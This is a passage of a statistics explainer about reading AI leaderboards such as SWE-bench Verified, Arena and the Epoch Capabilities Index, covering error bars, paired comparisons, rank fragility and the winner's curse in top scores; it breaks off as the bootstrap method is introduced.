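# Statistical pitfalls in judging which AI developer leads from volatile leaderboards

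## How leaderboards score models, and what it can mean to lead

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a common test or by people's votes. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. A developer, the company or laboratory that makes a model, often has many models on the same leaderboard. Developers quote leaderboard scores when they release a model, and other people use the scores to support broader claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, uses one leaderboard to compare the United States with China and concludes that the gap between them "has effectively closed".

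Whether a table can support a claim like that depends partly on what the board counts, and boards count quite different things.

### Tasks solved

The simplest leaderboards give every model the same fixed list of tasks and report the share it solves. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, works this way. Its tasks are real problem reports that users of 12 projects written in Python filed on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The model receives the project's code and the text of the report, and must change the code to fix the problem. Automatic tests then check whether the fix worked. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks. For the Verified version, which the SWE-bench team made with OpenAI, human reviewers kept 500 that had clear descriptions and correct tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs the test, reports that 93 software developers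 did the reviewing, three to each task. The score, which SWE-bench labels "% Resolved", is the percentage of tasks solved, so each task is worth 0.2 of a percentage point.

A language model cannot open files or run programs on its own. It needs a harness, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, and the choice of harness affects the score. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table from an independent testing company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in a minimal harness named mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The SWE-bench team therefore offers a "bash only" view, in which every model works through mini-SWE-agent with only a command line, though each score there still measures the model and harness together.

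### Votes between two answers

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no answer key. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A plain share of votes won would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes between pairs into one strength score for each AI model. The formula for the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

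```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))
```

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. To fit the model, a computer searches for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from the Elo ratings of chess players, and they make a 400-point gap equal to odds of ten to one.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so any gap on the board converts into an expected win rate. Stanford HAI reports that the best American model led the best Chinese model by 5 points in February 2025 and by 39 points in March 2026. A 5-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−5/400)), or 50.7% of votes between the two models. A 39-point lead gives 55.6%.

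| Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes | Where the gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | best US and best Chinese model, February 2025 |
| 7 | 51.0% | first and second place, November 2026 |
| 39 | 55.6% | best US and best Chinese model, March 2026 |
| 205 | 76.5% | OpenAI's and Google's best models, early 2023 |

Stanford HAI also expresses the two national gaps as percentages of the score, 0.4% and 2.7%. These percentages mean very little, because the Arena scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, each predicted win rate would stay the same, but the 39-point gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%.

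An Arena score is an estimate that depends on modelling choices as well as on votes. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into two-model comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in those votes, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for each bias.

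### One scale over many tests

A fixed test wears out. Once the best models solve nearly all of it, their scores bunch together at the top and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by Epoch AI, gets around this by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one number, even though no model has to take them all. A logistic curve, the same S-shape that underlies the Bradley–Terry formula, ties a model's general capability to its expected score on each benchmark:

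```
expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))
```

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates the difficulties from the models' scores. If models that took two tests did much worse on one, the fit assigns that test a higher difficulty, and a good score on it counts for more.

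Epoch AI explains that the units are arbitrary. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model by the developer Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Some results come from the developers' own reports, and developers may pick the flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds tests that it or other independent groups run, with the results reported whatever they are. Because the fit uses all the data at once, a new result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others.

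Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, a one-point lead equals a little under four weeks of progress.

### Error and rank

All of these boards work from limited data, so a different set of 500 programming tasks of the same kind, or a different million votes, would have produced slightly different scores. A model's true score is the one it would get with unlimited test questions or votes of the same kind, which no one can observe. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score due to limited data, and it shrinks as the data grow.

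A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, calculated so that over many repetitions such ranges would contain the true value a stated share of the time. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured score, and a 90% interval about 1.6. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48 with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, which implies a standard error of about 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

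Such an interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, and a larger sample of equally flawed tasks would not correct for those errors.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher, so it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Arena's "raw rank" has no ties, so on 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder ranked third and fourth with the same displayed score, 1,512. Arena also computes a "rank spread", the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. In the Vals AI table, first and seventh place are 2 percentage points apart, or ten tasks.

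### Four questions inside "who leads?"

Saying that a model or developer leads can mean that it is first today, has been first at some point, has been first for longest, or is ahead by more than the margin of error. The index data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 show how much the answers can differ.

First on that day was Claude Fable 5, so a snapshot names Anthropic.

Since September 2024, thirteen models have had the highest score when they came out. Ten were OpenAI's, two were Google DeepMind's and one, Claude Fable 5, was Anthropic's. The ever-first criterion counts a developer as a leader if it has held first place at any time in a period, so it would list all three developers as equals. Anthropic's place on that list also depends on which data file is used. In the September file, Claude Fable 5 has 162.48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71. In a second file, which Epoch AI published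 with a note on how long leads last, Claude Fable 5 has 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29, so Claude Fable 5 would never have taken first place.

OpenAI also leads on time spent in first place, though with an older model. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI puts the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. In the September file, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run with a score of 126.51 against 126.19. The length of the longest lead on record therefore depends on a margin of about a third of a point, while the 90% intervals around those two scores are about 7 and 9 points wide.

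The remaining kind of lead is one that exceeds the error, and on 1 September no model clearly had one. Three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, had scores inside Claude Fable 5's interval. Benchmark makers sometimes test directly whether a lead exceeds the error. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, but the gap was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced one that large. The next model scored only 46.5%. Anthropic therefore ranked first, but the results don't establish that it is ahead of OpenAI.

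### Model, developer or country

Leaderboards score entries, and a model can have more than one, so even giving each model a single score requires a decision. Arena's top fifteen on 22 November 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice, with a score of 1,503 at a "high" setting and 1,496 without it.

The usual convention is to rank developers by their best model. Using that rule, Stanford HAI put Anthropic first on Arena in March 2026 with a score of 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The rule rewards a single high score, and a developer that enters more models gets more chances at one. Counting places in the top fifteen can produce a different leader. In Arena's November table, Anthropic has eight of the top fifteen places but none of the top four. Google has four places, including the top three, and Meta has three.

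Countries are compared in the same way, using the best model from each country's best developer. The 5-point gap of February 2025 was between OpenAI's o1, at 1,405, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, at 1,400. Stanford HAI's own chapter describes the result in three different ways: R1 "trailed" the leading American model, R1 "briefly matched it", and DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. All three may be defensible for different days within the same few weeks, but a reader who sees only one could get a different idea of who led than a reader who sees another.

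The size of the gap between countries also depends on the leaderboard. In Epoch AI's September index data, the highest-scoring Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157.33. That is about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, or between four and five months at the recent pace of progress. The gap in Arena votes can't be converted into time this way.

### The standings in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Text Arena with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Arena (2026). The table covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes. The highest-ranked models from other developers were Meta's, in fourth place with 1,512, and Anthropic's, in fifth with 1,507. In the category for software and IT questions, Arena (2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon 1 point ahead of the runner-up, 1,549 to 1,548, which means it would be expected to win 50.1% of votes between the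 two.

Vals AI stopped running new models on SWE-bench Verified because scores had saturated. In its last standings, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0% (485 of 500 tasks), DeepSeek V4 Pro is second with 96.4% (482) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is third with 96.2% (481). If 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, as Epoch AI has estimated, that is 25 to 50 tasks, many more than the three that separate first from second. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark in February. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of benchmark material into models' training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

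Epoch AI's *Models* listed an OpenAI model released on 3 September 2026 first on the Epoch Capabilities Index early that month, with a score of 166. An Anthropic model released two days earlier was second with 164. In November, OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen of the Text Arena.

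## How much of a gap between two models is chance

In the last Vals AI table, three tasks out of 500 separate first place from second, and on Arena 7 points separate the top two models. Whether gaps like these reflect a real difference depends on how far luck could have moved each measured score from the true score. Scores can vary by chance because of which tasks were chosen, how a model's answers change from run to run, who happens to vote, and mistakes in grading. The error bars on leaderboards usually cover only some of these.

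### The choice of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions that nobody sees. The true score is then the share of the whole pool that the model would solve. If each task counts as either solved or not solved, the standard error of the measured score is

```
SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Take a model that solves 396 of 500 tasks, or 79.2%. Its standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 75.6% to 82.8%. Because n sits under a square root, halving that interval would take 2,000 tasks.

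The formula assumes each task is an independent draw. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about the same thing. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench Verified may have a milder form of the problem, since its 500 tasks come from 12 software projects.

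Few benchmarks draw their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some tasks. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. When tasks aren't drawn at random, the confidence interval applies to a pool of tasks like the ones on the test, which may differ from the work a reader cares about.

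### Running the same model again

A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Most leaderboards run each model once per task, so the score also depends on chance in that one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, repeating each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the combinations.

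The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model choose the most likely word every time. At that setting, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one of the harnesses. The servers that run a model introduce tiny rounding differences, which sometimes change a word. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then often tried different solutions.

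Much of this variation comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times. The model passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The standard deviation of its overall score was still only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancelled out.

The standard error formula already includes this variation when a model makes one attempt per task. For a single run, p(1 − p)/n is the total of two parts:

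```
total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs
```

In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the French developer Mistral's Devstral-2 model averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness, and its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points. Variance is the square of these figures, so variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the total variance, and the choice of tasks for the rest.

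An error bar for Devstral-2 based only on the spread between repeated runs would therefore be about half as wide as it should be. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for reporting its intervals this way.

Averaging several runs reduces only the part that comes from the runs. Indeed, the job-search company, gives a formula for the gain on its engineering blog:

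```
width with k runs = width with one run × √( (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k )
```

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from the choice of tasks. For Devstral-2 it is about 0.74, so five runs would narrow the interval by only 11%, and no number of runs could narrow it by more than 14%. Repeated runs would help more on some other tests, since Indeed's estimates of ρ on a set of exam questions ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

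### The people who vote

Arena's confidence intervals account for chance in which votes were collected, assuming that all the votes come from one unchanging population. They don't account for changes in who visits the site or for voters who click without reading.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much the top of such a ranking can depend on a few votes. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, then removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check whether the order actually changes. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

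| Data | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human voters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

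These numbers describe a worst case, because the method searches for the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mostly shows that the top two models were very nearly tied. Huang and colleagues find that rankings are more fragile where scores are closer. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The two models that changed places, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, are both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI led with or without the two votes.

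MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully written questions. It also covers only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead.

Careless voting distorts scores however many votes arrive. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena's November 2026 table has 9.24 million votes, about 160 times as many as the set they analysed. The extra votes greatly reduce sampling error, but if a tenth of them were careless, the scores would be distorted just as much as before.

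### Mistakes in grading

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale Labs, the benchmarking arm of the data company Scale AI, grades it by having OpenAI's o3-mini compare each answer with the answer key. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could produce small differences in borderline cases.

A judge can create a gap between two equal models if it treats their mistakes differently. Suppose each model answers 50% of the questions correctly and the judge accepts every correct answer. If the judge also accepts 5% of one model's wrong answers and 9% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes more persuasively, the measured scores will be 52.5% and 54.5%. The 2-point gap would remain even with a million questions. AI judges have biases that could cause such a gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation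 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply only rough fixes.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the usual standard errors with ones that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. In two applications, the usual ones were 53–70% smaller. In Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of answers grew, because more answers narrow the interval around an estimate that still includes the judge's errors.

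One remedy is to measure the AI judge's error rates on human-graded answers and correct its scores for those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that many corrected AI verdicts can sometimes give a more precise estimate than the smaller number of human verdicts that a budget allows.

The usual error bars cover the four sources of error as follows:

| Source of error | Formula interval, one run per task | Spread between repeated runs | Interval on votes |
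|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are independent | No | Yes, for the questions users ask |
| Variation between runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of voters | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, if the crowd stays the same |
| Grading | Random slips only | Random slips only | Careless votes count as ordinary votes |

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Leaderboards usually print one interval for each model, and readers look at whether the intervals overlap. That is the wrong test for two models that took the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for nearly every model, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores together and has less effect on the difference between them. The variance of the difference therefore has a third term, the covariance, which measures how far the two models' results move together:

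```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )
```

Here r is the task-by-task correlation between the two models' results. If r is zero, the last term disappears, leaving the formula for two models that took separate tests.

Suppose model A solves 396 of 500 tasks and model B solves 376, a gap of 4 points. Their 95% intervals are 75.6–82.8% and 71.4–79.0%, so they overlap. Whether the gap is significant still depends on which tasks each model solved, and the scores alone don't reveal that:

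| | Models find the same tasks hard | Results unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 342 | 298 |
| Only A solves | 54 | 98 |
| Only B solves | 34 | 78 |
| Neither solves | 70 | 26 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.3 to 7.7 points | −1.2 to 9.2 points |

A's lead is statistically significant in the first column, even though the two intervals overlap. The leaderboard would look the same in the second column, but the lead there could easily be chance.

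Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when their results are unrelated. As Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, two separate 95% intervals of equal width that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were really equal.

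Only tasks that one model solves and the other misses help to separate the two, so some gaps can be judged without the task-by-task results. Claude Opus 5 solved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro in the last Vals AI table. The evidence for Claude would be strongest if the models disagreed on only those three tasks. Even then, three disagreements between equal models would all go the same way 25% of the time, or 2 × (1/2)³, so the lead can't be significant. With one attempt per task, a lead must be at least six tasks to reach the 5% level. The ten-task gap between first and seventh place would be significant only if the seventh model solved no more than five tasks that Claude missed.

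Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error at a score of 79.2% is 1.8 points, so a gap needs to be about two standard errors, or 3.6 points, to be significant.

Repeated runs help much more once the comparison is paired, because pairing removes much of the error from the choice of tasks. Wang shows this with two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Their SWE-bench Verified scores showed no meaningful difference when treated as separate tests. A paired comparison gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5.

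A test also needs enough tasks to detect a real lead most of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead at the 5% significance level, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which is 5.2 points for the pair in the first column of the table. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point lead takes about 970 independent questions, under assumptions that leave out variation between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Bjarnason and colleagues, analyzing their own runs, found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

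### Near-ties on real leaderboards

Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a visual reasoning test on the Scale Labs site, with 55.4 ± 4.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks second with 53.6 ± 4.1. The page has no explanation of the ± figures, but they are probably 95% intervals, because Scale's ± figures for Humanity's Last Exam match 1.96 standard errors from the formula.

On that reading, the standard errors are about 2.1 points each. If the two models' results were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, and a gap of 1.8 points or more would appear about 55% of the time between equal models. With a correlation of 0.5, which Wang's rule of thumb implies for two models with similar scores, a gap that large would appear about 40% of the time. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9 for the lead to be significant. These calculations also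 assume that someone chose Argon before seeing the scores, but a top score is more likely than others to be too high.

The third-place model on the same board, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, better illustrates why overlap misleads. It scores 46.6 ± 3.8, so its interval reaches up to 50.4, while GPT-6 Astra's reaches down to 49.5. Scale's ranking rule for Humanity's Last Exam counts one model as better than another only if its interval lies entirely above the other's, so by that rule Astra would not count as better than Sol. But the gap between them is 7.0 points and its standard error is at most about 2.9, unless their results are negatively correlated, so the p-value is about 0.014 or lower. Astra is very probably better than Sol on this test, though correcting for comparing many pairs would weaken the result.

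The top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were much closer. In the file that Epoch AI published with its note on how long leads last, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 (interval 158.43 to 170.30) and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00 (interval 158.16 to 169.22). The 0.29-point gap equals about a week of progress at the recent pace, and each interval is more than 11 points wide.

Two separate intervals can't settle this comparison either, because the scores share some errors. For example, if the fit puts a benchmark's difficulty too high, that raises the score of every model that did well on it. A direct test would recalculate both scores many times from resampled data and record the difference each time. Even that test is very unlikely to show that one model leads, because the two models' errors would need a correlation above 0.99 for a gap this small to be distinguishable from chance. Epoch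 AI's September file, which has the two models in the opposite order, is consistent with a tie.

Both intervals also extend about three times as far above the score as below it, which a plus-or-minus figure would hide. These data therefore put a much tighter limit on how weak the two models could be than on how strong they could be.

### How developers and researchers report error

Most benchmark papers give no measure of error. Of the 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 2026, *evalci*, which presents software for comparing models, still described the usual practice as reporting a score without an error bar. The paper notes that every method in the software is decades old.

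When developers do show error bars, the bars often extend one standard error to each side of the score. Such a bar contains the true score only about 68% of the time and is about half as wide as a 95% interval. Suppose two models score 55% and 50%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their standard-error bars run from 53 to 57 and from 48 to 52, so they don't overlap. But if the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points and the p-value is about 0.08, so the gap isn't significant. Because the two kinds of bar look alike, readers can wrongly infer a lead from standard-error bars that don't overlap, or a tie from 95% intervals that do.

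Labels on error bars would prevent much of the confusion, but they are often missing. Arawjo found that Scale called its figures only a "range", that Anthropic explained how it computed its error bars but didn't give the confidence level, and that Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The one report Arawjo found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, which evaluates AI models. The author guidelines in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ask researchers to state which kind of bar they show and which sources of variation it covers.

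Whether the 7-point gap between Astra and Sol is significant depends on what Scale's ± figures represent. If they are single standard errors, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points, assuming the two models' results are unrelated, and the gap is not significant.

Even a correctly labelled interval for each model leaves out the covariance between two models' results. Miller recommends that developers also publish the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their results. A ranked list has no obvious place for those figures, since a board with 50 models has 1,225 pairs. Wang instead proposes that leaderboards release every model's result on every question, as SWE-bench does, so that anyone can calculate the paired difference between any two models.

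## Why the top score is usually too high

The error bars described so far are right for a model that someone picked before seeing any scores. But a leaderboard's top model is first because it scored highest, which can happen through ability, luck or both. Across many leaderboards, the top models will have had more good luck than bad, so their scores will be too high on average, a tendency called the winner's curse.

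The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, each relies on its own estimate of the oil in the ground, and a company that has overestimated is the most likely to win. Decision theorists call a closely related problem the optimizer's curse. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem arises even when people choose well. If all the scores are equally noisy, the model with the highest score is still the best guess at the best model, but its score is probably too high.

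### Two equal models, then many

Take two models with the same true score, and suppose their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors. Each score is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. The higher of the two can be written as

```
max(A, B) = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2
```

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the two models are equally good, the first term is right on average, but the second is never negative, so the higher score is too high by half the average gap. If each score has a standard error of σ, this excess is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. On a test of 500 tasks where both models truly solve 79.2%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the higher score will be about 1 point too high on average.

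With n equal models, the chance that every error is below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is. The expected value of the largest error, in standard errors, follows from that:

```
E[max] = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx
```

Here φ is the normal bell curve. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (Michelen, 2019) lists exact values for two to five models and notes that no closed formula is known for general n, but a computer can easily evaluate the integral.

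The chance that a normal error exceeds x standard errors falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so among n models, about n × e^(−x²/2) should have errors larger than x standard errors. This count drops to one when x = √(2 ln n), which gives a rough estimate of how the largest error grows with n. The estimate is too high for leaderboards of realistic size.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, gives a better one. If M_n is the largest of n independent normal errors, then as n grows

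```
P( (M_n − b_n) / a_n ≤ x ) → exp(−e^(−x))

a_n = 1 / √(2 ln n)
b_n = √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2 × √(2 ln n))
```

The curve on the right is the Gumbel distribution, which has a mean of about 0.577, so the expected maximum is approximately b_n + 0.577 × a_n. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022), a machine-learning paper that needs the same result, notes that the proof requires a separate theorem to show that the mean converges, because a distribution can converge without its mean doing so.

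| Equal models | Expected maximum, in standard errors | √(2 ln n) | Gumbel approximation | Inflation on 500 tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 5.9 |

The expected inflation of the top score grows slowly with the size of the leaderboard, rising by less than one standard error between ten equally good models and a hundred. The inflation also becomes more predictable, because the standard deviation of the largest error falls from about 0.59 standard errors with ten models to about 0.43 with a hundred.

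This makes the usual 95% confidence interval unreliable for the leader. With ten independently scored, equally good models, the leader's interval contains its true score only 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰), because it misses whenever the largest error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With a hundred such models, the interval contains the true score only 8% of the time.

The Gumbel limit requires independent errors, equally good models, and errors with a normal-shaped tail. If errors are occasionally enormous, a different limit applies and the maximum grows much faster. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, which instead restricts how high the maximum can go. At a true score of 79% on 500 tasks, that ceiling is more than 11 standard errors away and hardly matters. At 97%, where the last SWE-bench Verified leaders stood, it is about four standard errors away, so the formulas somewhat exaggerate how much luck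 can raise a score.

### When models share their luck

The independence condition fails on almost every leaderboard, because the models take the same tasks. As in a paired comparison, the luck that they share cancels out, and only the rest of the error can decide who wins. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation becomes

```
inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × E[max]
```

If ten equally good models take the same 500 tasks and their errors are independent, the top score will be 2.8 points too high on average. The inflation falls to 2.0 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.9 points if the correlation is 0.9. At any correlation, the average inflation can't exceed σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard error of each score and n is the number of models. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random graphs, states this bound. For ten models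 on these 500 tasks, the bound is 3.9 points.

In the last Vals AI table for SWE-bench Verified, the top seven models were within ten tasks of each other. If those models were really equal and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score would be about 0.7 points too high, or slightly less because scores can't exceed 100%. That is between three and four tasks, and Claude Opus 5 led by three.

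The right correlation to use depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation for five versions of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each trained further in a different way. They used two tests, MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. When they pooled all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying ranks models by the plain average of their scores on separate tests, and on that average the correlation was only 0.46.

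The two figures differ because the smaller test, GSM8K, has the noisier score. It accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the versions' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.40. Using the pooled figure would underestimate the inflation in the ranked score by more than half, since √(1 − 0.90) is 0.32 and √(1 − 0.46) is 0.73. The correlation also depends on what is resampled. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's subjects instead of its individual questions, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92.

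### When some models really are better

Models on a leaderboard are rarely equal, and a model that is far ahead needs no luck to come first. For two models, the expected overstatement of the winner's score is

```
inflation = s × φ(d / s)
```

where d is the true gap between them and s is the standard error of the difference. If d is zero, this is 0.40 × s, which for independent scores is the 0.56σ from before. As d grows past two or three times s, the inflation almost disappears.

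*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two independent models tested on 500 tasks. If the models' true scores are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is on average 1.25 points too high, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the true scores are 50% and 60%, the winner's score is on average only 0.008 points too high.

With three options the pattern is similar. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their article *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated choices among three options whose true values were equally spaced:

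| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Overestimate of the chosen option, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error in its simulation, the original article gave an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of one standard error. The corrected figure is more than twice that, so the overestimate is still sizeable when the right option wins most of the time.

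The number of entries on a board is a poor guide to the inflation of its top score. The official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries in February 2026. If all of them had been equally good, with independent errors, the expected inflation would have been about 4.9 points. But most were too far behind the leaders to have a realistic chance of coming first. Estimating the real figure requires knowing how many models are close to the top, how close they are, and how correlated their errors are.

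### Measuring the inflation on real leaderboards

Xu and colleagues estimate it directly from the task-by-task results. Their method is a bootstrap, which treats the tasks on the test as a stand-in for the unlimited pool of possible tasks and draws new tests from them. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

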